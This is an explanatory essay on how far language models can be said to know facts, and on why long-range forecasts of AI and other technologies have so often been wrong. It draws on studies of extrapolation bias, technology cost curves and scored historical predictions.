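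Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects, including classics and advanced mathematics. When it came out in January 2025, the best models scored about 9%. Google later reported a score of 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without web search or other tools. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers in chemistry and biology. Both tests also require reasoning, so the scores do not measure stored facts alone.

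The same kind of system can fail on simple facts, often without warning. In a September 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers reported results on short factual questions chosen because earlier models had got them wrong. One model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered slightly fewer correctly, 22%, but it declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong. The researchers blamed tests that reward guessing by giving no credit for a blank. In October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters published an assessment of about 3,000 answers by AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major errors of accuracy in 20%.

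### Is answering the same as knowing?

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that such errors follow from the method, because training rewards plausible text, which need not be correct. In one of their examples, a physician asked ChatGPT for its source and got a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist. Lenat had spent almost forty years on the rival method, but the objection does not depend on that. They want a system that can trace where each piece of its knowledge came from and work out what follows from it. When someone asks Cyc whether the Earth can run a marathon, it can print the steps that lead to "no", including the rule that inanimate objects cannot run marathons.

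In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could often use a fact in only one direction. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. A person who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can answer both questions. Cyc could too, because its builders had entered the relation between parent and child along with its inverse.

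One reply is that Lenat and Marcus ask for more than people can do. Most people know that granite is heavy but could not say where they learned it, and Lenat and Marcus concede that their standard is higher than the one people usually apply to each other. If knowledge is information that a system can use correctly, we can test for it by changing the question. A model that has only memorised an answer will fail on a reversed question or one about invented material, so a model that succeeds has knowledge by this definition, wherever it got the information. By this standard, language models know a great deal, though they can use some of it only when a question is worded in certain ways, and they are poor at distinguishing what they know from what they are making up.

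The declined answers in OpenAI's results suggest that training can reduce that last fault. Lenat and Marcus preferred to combine the two methods, using a language model for broad knowledge and a system like Cyc to check the reasoning. Interest in hand-built knowledge has also survived. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that the goal of a comprehensive store of knowledge "still persists", and at least two of the 32 authors had worked on Cyc.

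## When does a straight line mislead, and in which direction?

A straight line was a reasonable forecast of machine knowledge as long as people had to type in every fact. In a 1963 article on computers, quoted by Muehlhauser, Claude Shannon warned that "we are inclined to extrapolate into the future along a straight line", while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. As a result, he wrote, most prophecies turn out "far too conservative".

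Shannon's second reason why forecasts fail is that people predict from past trends, so they cannot foresee "great and sudden mutations" in science. For example, they predict faster trains and dismiss the aeroplane as fanciful. A better curve fixes the first problem but not this one, since even a perfect forecast of train speeds would have left out the aeroplane.

His own expectations for AI were cautious. He thought the next ten or twenty years would bring remarkable advances in heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to search for answers. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, though he thought the work had a long-term future. Neural networks gave machines broad knowledge much later, but this came from text and computing power more than from any discovery about the brain.

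### Three curves

A straight line drawn through two past values gives forecasts that are too low if the yearly gain keeps growing, because the real curve bends upward, and too high if the yearly gain shrinks.

Suppose a quantity is 1 in 1970 and doubles every two years. It reaches 32 in 1980 and 32,768 in 2000. A forecaster who knows only the 1970 and 1980 figures adds 31 for each of the next two decades and predicts 94 for 2000, which is too low by a factor of about 350. Most of the error comes late. For 1982, the same line gives 38 when the true figure is 64, which is too low by a factor of about 1.7.

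The same progress can also make a straight line far too optimistic if the forecaster plots a price. Suppose the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. The price of a fixed amount of computing then halves every two years, from $1 in 1970 to 50 cents in 1972. A straight line through those two prices reaches zero in 1974, when the actual price is still 25 cents.

On an S-curve, the error of a straight-line forecast changes direction halfway up. The curve levels off near a ceiling, such as the 100% limit on the share of homes with a telephone. The table uses an invented S-curve with a ceiling of 100 and its midpoint in 1990, given by 100 / (1 + e^(−0.2*t*)), where *t* is the number of years after 1990. The other columns extend the pace of growth in 1970 or in 1990 in a straight line.

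| Year | Actual value | Line from 1970 | Exponential from 1970 | Line from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | |
| 1980 | 12 | 5 | 13 | |
| 1990 | 50 | 9 | 91 | 50 |
| 2000 | 88 | 12 | 651 | 100 |
| 2010 | 98 | 16 | 4,640 | 150 |

At the midpoint the quantity is rising by 5 points a year, its fastest pace, so a line drawn there soon passes the ceiling. A line drawn in 1970 is much too low, by a factor of about seven in 2000. The exponential forecast from 1970 fits very well for ten years, but by 2000 it is about seven times too high. A forecaster in 1980 could not have told from the data which of the two to trust, because the early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential.

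*The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) uses transport as its example. Transport technology seemed to be improving exponentially, and people extended the trend. Airliners now cruise at about the speed of the first jets of the late 1950s, so the aeroplane, Shannon's example of a sudden mutation, reached a limit of its own.

In the third case, a straight line is exactly right. Suppose a program gains two points on a test each time its computing power doubles, and computing power doubles every two years. The score then rises by one point a year, so between 1970 and 2000 it gains 30 points while computing power grows 32,768-fold. The score rises in a straight line because it depends on the logarithm of computing power, which grows by a fixed amount each year.

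GPT-3's trivia scores were roughly of this kind. From the smallest version to the largest, the number of weights grew 1,400-fold, or about ten and a half doublings, and the score rose from 4% to 64%, an average of just under six points per doubling. That rate could not have continued for long, because another seven doublings would have taken the score past 100%.

Because of the combinatorial explosion, exponential growth in computing can produce roughly linear progress. For the family of molecules in the DENDRAL group's table, a program that tries every structure has 989 to check at ten carbon atoms and 11,428,365 at twenty, an increase of about thirteen and a half doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, the program needs 27 years to get from ten atoms to twenty without taking longer to run. Measured by the size of the molecule, progress would be about one more atom every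 two or three years, even though the speed of the computer was growing exponentially.

The direction of the error depends on what the forecaster measures. Computing per dollar curves upward, the price of computing levels off, and a test score can rise in a straight line for decades or stop at its maximum. Human-level machine intelligence has no agreed unit, so in 1972 nobody had past values to fit a line or a curve to.

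### Do people really think in straight lines?

Shannon described straight-line extrapolation as a human habit, and psychologists later tested for it. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed psychology students at Penn State an imaginary pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974, and asked them to predict the 1979 value intuitively. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000. The researchers found that in tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the correct figure.

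Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the result in a formula. If a series multiplies by e^*b* each year, most people extend it as though it multiplied by αe^(β*b*), where α varies from person to person and β is about 0.2 for a list of numbers and 0.04 for a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone looking at the pollution index would expect growth of 22% a year instead of 172%, and would predict about 400. A line through the last two figures gives 613, so people can underestimate growth by more than a straight line does.

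A longer series does not help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes Stango and Zinman's definition of it as a tendency to "linearize" exponential functions, but people may not actually be extrapolating in straight lines. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each and instructions not to use formulas. If an exponential series falls from 22,026 to 403 in four years, it should be at 3 five years later, but a line through its last two values drops below zero within a year. Anyone who thought in straight lines would therefore expect far too steep a fall. Most of the students expected too gentle a fall, though they came much closer than people do with rising series, and the best quarter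 were about right.

Researchers disagree about how people misjudge exponential growth. *Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984) argued that people's answers fit a polynomial, such as a curve with a squared term, better than a misjudged exponential. Both accounts predict that people will underestimate fast growth.

Another group in the Utrecht experiment estimated when a falling series would reach a given level. The right answer was always 1980, and even the students three-quarters of the way down the ranking answered between 1980 and 1982. AI forecasters were also naming years, so the bias may have affected them less than the pollution index results suggest, but the experiment did not test dates for rising series.

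Later studies found the same bias with other tasks. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots, by pointing or by giving a number. The participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

The spread of the coronavirus was a real case of exponential growth. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people saw it as largely linear. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes how, in mid-March 2020, Americans taking part online learned the number of infections and how long that number took to double, and then predicted the next fifteen days. Those who had help working through the arithmetic step by step made smaller errors and supported social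 distancing more.

The help worked because people can easily calculate exponential growth, even though they guess it badly. Researchers such as Moravec, who extrapolated computer power in the 1970s, calculated it. The people who answered Michie's poll may have relied on intuition, and training in mathematics would not necessarily have kept them from underestimating growth. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that the bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. But underestimating growth should have made the poll's predicted dates too late, and more than a quarter of them were too early.

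### Testing the rules on real technologies

A calculated forecast can still fail, because trends change. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, measured how often this happens by testing six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the data available up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with the actual costs in later years.

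Two of the rules did well. Under Moore's law, in its general form, the cost of a product falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but by a small margin. Total production usually grew exponentially, so it doubled at regular intervals and both rules predicted nearly the same thing.

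The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more elaborate rule that combined time with production. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A rule with more terms to adjust can fit chance patterns in past data that will not recur.

Wright's law again only slightly outperformed Moore's in a follow-up test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). When one of them made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction, so agreement between the two adds little reassurance. Wright's law also describes the cost of reaching space. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, the cost per kilogram fell by 0.34% for every 1% increase in the total payload ever launched, or about 21% per doubling. That rate was fitted to past launches and may not hold for future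 ones, since Nordhaus's rule also fitted past data.

How fast do the errors grow? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula and checked it against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, reaching up to twenty years ahead. They treated each technology's cost as a random walk. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount, the trend, plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. Someone who estimates the trend from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead should expect an average squared error of

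(*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3) × (τ + τ² / *m*)

in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, squared. The τ in the brackets comes from shocks that pile up between now and the target year. The τ²/*m* comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, a mistake that the forecaster repeats for every year of the forecast.

For most of their tests, Farmer and Lafond used only five past changes (*m* = 5), for which the formula gives squared errors of 2.4 at one year, 60 at ten and 200 at twenty. The typical error is the square root of these, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty. The actual squared errors were about double the predicted values, because a shock in one direction tended to be followed by another in the same direction, but they grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted. Longer records helped, unlike in the experiments with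 people. With sixteen past changes, the predicted squared error at twenty years falls from 200 to 52.

Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and nearly thirty times the bottom for 2030.

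Farmer and Lafond made a similar forecast for the panels themselves, which cost 82 cents a watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. That trend implied a price of 27 cents in 2024. Chinese factories were selling them for about 10 cents that year, so the exponential forecast underestimated the fall in price. The actual price was still within the formula's 95% range for 2024, which runs from about 6 cents to $1.30.

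Across all the technologies they studied, Farmer and Lafond found no clear tendency for forecasts up to eleven years ahead to be too high or too low. Beyond that, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, although few of their records were long enough to test this. Computers may be an exception. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that hardware performance improved faster than exponentially over long spans, meaning that the percentage gain rose over time.

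These results make trend forecasting look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to remove. For several decades, even experts predicted costs for American nuclear power that were only about a third of the actual costs.

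All these records also give the cost of things people could already buy. They support Moravec's decision to extrapolate the price of computing exponentially, but they don't help predict when a machine that nobody has built will arrive, because it has no cost to track.

### Why were so many AI dates too early?

Simon and Newell's chess champion, Good's ultraintelligent machine and most of the nine products in the 1973 survey were late, even though forecasts should come true early if people underestimate exponential growth. A forecast date depends on two guesses, one about the speed of progress and the other about how far there is to go. A forecaster who underestimates the speed can still name too early a year if the goal is much further away than it looks.

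Bernard Widrow's plan of 1962 shows how large the second error could be. Widrow hoped people would teach his learning machine in their own language. According to Brooks, the machine had 102 adjustable weights, and Widrow meant to build one with 1,500 within a year. Brooks estimates that conversing in English took more than a billion times as many weights as the planned machine would have had. A billionfold increase is thirty doublings, which at one every two years would take sixty years, from 1962 to 2022. The neat result is partly luck, because the number of weights did not grow that steadily and weights were not the only thing missing. Someone who knew how large an increase was needed and how fast it would come could still have made a fair estimate in 1962, but nobody knew the size of the increase.

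Exponential growth can limit the delay caused by underestimating the computing power required. If power doubles every two years, a thousandfold underestimate makes a forecast about twenty years too early, the time ten doublings take. Under straight-line growth, the same mistake makes the wait about a thousand times longer than expected. Moravec's date could therefore have been too early because he underestimated the power required or because programs arrived later than the hardware, without any wild error in his arithmetic.

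A more popular explanation is Amara's law, which says that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future. Brooks lists this mistake first among his "seven deadly sins" of predicting the future of AI.

A straight line can produce this pattern if it starts out too steep. An enthusiast might expect the quantity from the earlier example, which is 1 in 1970 and doubles every two years, to gain 10 every year. She predicts 101 for 1980, but the actual value is 32, so people call her forecast hype. She predicts 201 for 1990, but the actual value is 1,024. Her line is too high until about 1985 and too low afterward. She overestimates the initial pace, and for fifteen years this hides her other mistake, which is to expect steady growth when growth is accelerating.

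The evidence for Amara's law is thin, however. Brooks supports it with two cases, Widrow's machine and the automatic stenographers and translators that Edmund Berkeley predicted in 1949. In 1988 he cited both as examples of hype, and in 2025, after they had largely come true, he linked them to the law. Predictions that never came true would not fit it. In the 1960s, for example, many planners expected most long-distance passengers to fly faster than sound before the end of the century, and they overestimated that technology in the long run as well as the short.

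The law is also hard to refute, because the short run has no defined length. A late technology counts as being in its short run until it succeeds, and then as a long-run success that people underestimated. The nine products fit the law's first half, since full versions came a median of 43 years late. They provide no test of the second half, because the experts published no forecasts of what the products would do half a century later.

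The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had an explanation that applies more directly to AI. He popularized the phrase "first-step fallacy", which he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that a simple program that works must be the first step towards an intelligent machine. *Fortune* magazine used the phrase in a 1982 article that Muehlhauser quotes, and added that researchers who tried to take the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion. The critic who compared AI researchers to a man climbing a tree to reach the moon was making the same point.

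This is also extrapolation, but it assumes, without knowing, that the goal lies on the line. Winograd's program understood orders about blocks. If understanding language only takes more objects and words, the program had covered a measurable part of the distance. If it also takes knowledge of councils, revolutions and everything else people talk about, doubling the number of blocks would have brought the program hardly any nearer.

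Dreyfus attacked the field's optimism in a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak but concluded that its criticisms of the AI methods of the day were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly replied to it and often misrepresented its arguments when they did. He thought someone who spent more than forty hours studying the field in the late 1960s would probably have come to share Shannon's caution.

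A first success may still turn out to be a first step. Widrow's 102 weights belonged to the same family of methods that later produced language models. A critic who called them a dead end in 1962 would have been wrong, though nobody could have shown it for decades. The first-step fallacy explains why early dates had so little support, but it gives no basis for predicting a later one.

### Where a straight line is good enough

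Straight lines work better over short periods than Shannon suggested, because any smooth curve looks nearly straight close up. Suppose a forecaster draws a new line each year through the last two yearly figures. The table shows how far her forecast falls short at three rates of exponential growth.

| Growth | One year ahead | Five years ahead | Thirty years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | less than 0.1% | 0.5% | 12% |
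| 10% a year | 0.8% | 10% | 79% |
| Doubling every two years | 9% | 56% | more than 99% |

How far a straight-line forecast misleads depends on how much the quantity will grow before the target date. The line is safe if the quantity will grow by much less than a doubling, and useless after ten doublings. A quantity growing 2% a year less than doubles in thirty years, so a straight line over that period introduces little error. Computing power in the 1970s grew that much in a year or two.

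Lines also have an advantage when nobody knows the true shape of the curve. In the S-curve example, extending the exponential from 1970 gave a forecast for 2010 that was off by a factor of almost fifty, while the line was off by a factor of about six. Redrawing the line every year also shows fairly soon whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

Forecasters can extrapolate exponential growth with a straight line if they plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, such as two or ten. Ciccione and colleagues found that people extend straight lines well, and other experiments during the pandemic found that people predicted infections more accurately from logarithmic charts than from ordinary ones. AI researchers now use such a scale to plot the length of tasks their systems can complete. The line can still bend if growth slows near a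 limit, and the chart can't be used to predict a new method, just as a chart of train speeds could not have been used to predict the aeroplane.

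## What do studies of old forecasts show about long-range prediction?

Researchers measure how often long-range forecasts were right by collecting old ones whose dates have arrived and comparing them with what happened. For forecasts of more than ten years, reported accuracy ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from differences in how researchers chose forecasts and what they counted as a success.

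### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely in the last third of the century. Albright found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) that fewer than half had arrived on time.

According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for one that had not come true yet, 4 for one that was wrong, and 5 for "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% met this standard. The widespread use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts,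 and human hibernation was among the worst-rated.

Averaging the scores can give odd results. If six experts gave a forecast a 2 and the other two gave it a 3, it would average 2.25 and fail, although three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true. With four 1s and four 3s, it would pass, although half the panel thought it had not happened. Muehlhauser doubts that this changed the overall results much.

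It is harder to say whether 45% is a bad score. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same innovations, so there is no way to tell which forecasts were easy. One standard is the confidence of Kahn and Wiener themselves, who wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. But they also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, so they may not have meant this as a forecast.

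Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were confident in their 100 main forecasts, because their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they put at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they must have thought everything on the main list was likelier than that. Someone who gave all 100 forecasts a 90% chance, and saw 45 come true, would have a Brier score of 0.45 (lower is better). Giving each forecast a 50% chance would score 0.25, and giving each 65% would score 0.29.

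About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to computing's steadily rising capability and falling costs, trends that were already under way in 1967 and that forecasters could extend.

In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) drew a different lesson from the same book. He found that projecting the trends of 1966 would have overestimated change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living by a wide margin, and underestimated it only in electronics. Kay and Albright can both be right, because checking whether each innovation on a list happened does not show whether the forecasters underestimated how far it would go. The forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere came true, but it would have been just as true with a hundredth as many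 computers.

### Will it happen, and when?

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest score, an average of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated how true each statement was. A technology counted if any advanced country had tested a working system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. Information technology again did best, with forecasts about sensors, communications and command averaging 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

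Some of the choices behind this score were generous. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, so a guarded "possible if research goes well" became a plain prediction. This made some forecasts bolder than intended, and it means the score does not show whether anyone knew which forecasts were doubtful. A planner in 1999 could not have relied on every forecast on the list, because some contradicted each other. One source predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while others predicted an airborne laser able to destroy enemy aircraft.

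Kott and Perconti think a more serious weakness of their study is that it did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten weapons but missed the ten most important ones could still get a perfect score.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a much stricter test. According to Kott and Perconti, it required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1973 for 1985 would have had to come true between about the middle of 1981 and the middle of 1988. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones. A technology that arrived ten years early would fail this test and pass the Army's. Fye and colleagues removed horizons of more than twenty years as outliers,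 so the 14% does not cover thirty-year forecasts.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This fits the nine imaginary products of 1973, most of which proved feasible but arrived decades late. Overall, though, the forecasts in the study were as likely to be too late as too early. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007) similarly reports that in American industry since 1950, some technologies fell short of the forecasts and others greatly exceeded them.

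Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, also wrote a report on old forecasts for the US Defense Department in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives its main results, which are much the same as Fye's. Forecasting method and time horizon mattered more than most other attributes, and trend methods predicted timing better than opinion-based methods did. The two studies may have used many of the same forecasts, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. Mullins's later and larger *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder. A sample that size reduces the effect of chance, but it can still be biased if only certain kinds of forecast survive in print.

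A 2011 study, which Kott and Perconti summarise, comes closest to a fair test of thirty-year forecasts. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Because half the predictions were that something would not happen, tossing a coin is a reasonable comparison, and it would get 13 or more right about once in twenty tries. The forecasters probably had some skill, but the test was small and covered only one field.

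### Ninety-five dates for human-level machines

These studies are not mainly about AI, but *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is. It used the MIRI dataset of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts later found few forecasts from before 1980 in the same dataset.

To compare the forecasts, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He replaced ranges with their midpoints. This works well for Good's "1984 to 2004", but it would turn McCarthy's "five to 500 years", counted from 1977, into 2229. For a survey he used the median answer, so Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists would count the same as one person's remark to a journalist.

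The predicted arrival dates did not converge over the years, and they often differed by fifty years. Only one date can be right, so most of the predictions must be wrong. Agreement would not have proved that the forecasters knew more, though, since they might have copied one another.

In 34 of the 95 predictions, the machine was expected in 16 to 25 years. A popular explanation is that forecasters choose a date soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for a failed prediction to embarrass them in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the pattern, but the dates alone cannot establish the motive. They found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect the machine to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those dates fell within five years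 of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. Moravec, Good and Brooks were each counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others, because they had given reasons for only some of them. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but had already repeated the finding in a 2014 paper.

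Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation, using an edited version of the data:

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. If the differences are real, people who had chosen to work on general AI expected it sooner than their colleagues did, and much sooner than outsiders, but the table does not show which group was right.

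There are other reasons to doubt that expertise helps much in predicting dates. Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research showing that experts do best at tasks they repeat often, with quick feedback on their mistakes. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts a thinking machine in thirty years may make the forecast once and never learn the answer. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened. He found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy.

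### The experts at Dartmouth and the outsider

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases closely in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. One was the 1955 proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. In it, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM suggested that ten men spend two months at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, working on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

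Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the proposal by what people knew in 1955. Its authors included some of the best computer scientists alive. They had broken the subject into parts and understood that a machine could not simply search every possibility. Computers could already do arithmetic that only skilled people had managed before, and there was no obvious reason to think English would be much harder. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a sensible reader would have trusted these men and been badly misled.

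This is slightly unfair to the proposal. Its forecast was too hopeful, but it was only for a "significant advance" on "one or more" of the problems if the right group worked on them for a summer.

The opposite case was Dreyfus, who had no background in computing. In his 1965 report he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that programs would struggle with ambiguous language. But he also thought computers might be near their limit, and he recommended thinking about "non-digital" machines. Language models run on digital computers, so on a literal reading he was wrong. Muehlhauser reads him more charitably, because Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the day, and those methods did run into trouble.

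A reader in 1965 who judged by credentials would have chosen the wrong side. Most outsiders who attacked AI are forgotten, though, so the two cases do not show that outsiders are generally better. Muehlhauser also read a 1961 attack by the librarian Mortimer Taube, but stopped after four chapters that he found unpersuasive.

### Who marks the forecasts?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

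| Verdict | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 58 | 11% |

Kurzweil got 27% of his predictions right if only those rated "true" count, and about 42% if those rated "weakly true" count too. Reviews he commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%), and later 127 of 147 (86%). The lists of predictions differed, but not by enough to explain the gap.

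Armstrong and colleagues still thought 42% was impressive, since many of the predictions were specific. They credited his successes to his method of extending exponential trends in computing, but trusted his judgement less because he did not seem to learn from his misses. However, they had no good way to measure how hard the predictions had been.

Other futurists also grade their own forecasts generously. One futurist reports on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues scored about 67%, and he admits that Albright's much lower result was "a little cold water".

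Independent scorers can also disagree. In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had commissioned the work, concluded that the track record of futurists seemed fine. The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group far more harshly, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and finding John Naisbitt, who wrote bestsellers about social trends, too vague to score. Since the two projects covered different people, both could be right about their own samples. Neither sample consists of AI researchers, so the disagreement is mainly useful as a warning that results depend heavily on which forecasters are chosen and how strictly they are marked.

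Vague forecasts are the easiest to score generously. One military forecast was that a system would use automated target recognition. A judge reading this in 2018 naturally thinks of the systems that exist in 2018, whatever the writer had in mind in 1996. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their judges had to guess at such details and may have guessed differently from one another.

Researchers who score old forecasts sometimes write the forecasts themselves, based on their reading of a text. John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 imagines a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. Searle said explicitly that the argument set no limit on what a machine could do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from his paper, including one that the rule-based programs of the time would not succeed, and scored two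 of the three as correct. They were open about doing this, but the score partly reflects their own interpretation of the paper.

### Fame, hindsight and dependence

People also tend to remember forecasts that were badly wrong, sometimes in a distorted form. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser checked the passage and found that Simon expected people to keep their advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that involve dealing with customers face to face. Simon may not have been predicting human-level machine intelligence.

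It was only before 1950 that experts failed to foresee how important computers would become, according to Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho's abstract, which the IT History Society reprints. They used articles published up to 1964 to check another familiar story, that nobody foresaw the change.

Judging forecasting by its most famous successes makes it look better than it is, just as judging it by its most famous failures makes it look hopeless. In 2014, newspapers praised Asimov's fifty-year-old predictions for that year as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti knew of no systematic count. Albright avoided both errors by scoring a complete list of predictions.

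Hindsight is harder to avoid, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was obvious all along and may even remember having predicted it. A judge in 2000 could easily think business computing was a safe prediction and hibernation a silly one, although both were on the same list of very likely innovations. Armstrong and colleagues told their volunteers to ask whether a prediction would have helped someone planning in 1999, rather than whether it looked impressive afterwards. That helps, but people who know the outcome can't fully set it aside.

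The least obvious problem is that forecasts in the same study tend to succeed or fail together. If computers keep getting cheaper, a dozen forecasts that depend on cheap computers may all come true. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent forecasts a set is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of forecasts and *r* is the average correlation between their outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 forecasts are equivalent to about nine unrelated ones. A score of 45% on Kahn and Wiener's forecasts would then have a margin of error of about 32 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 if the forecasts were unrelated.

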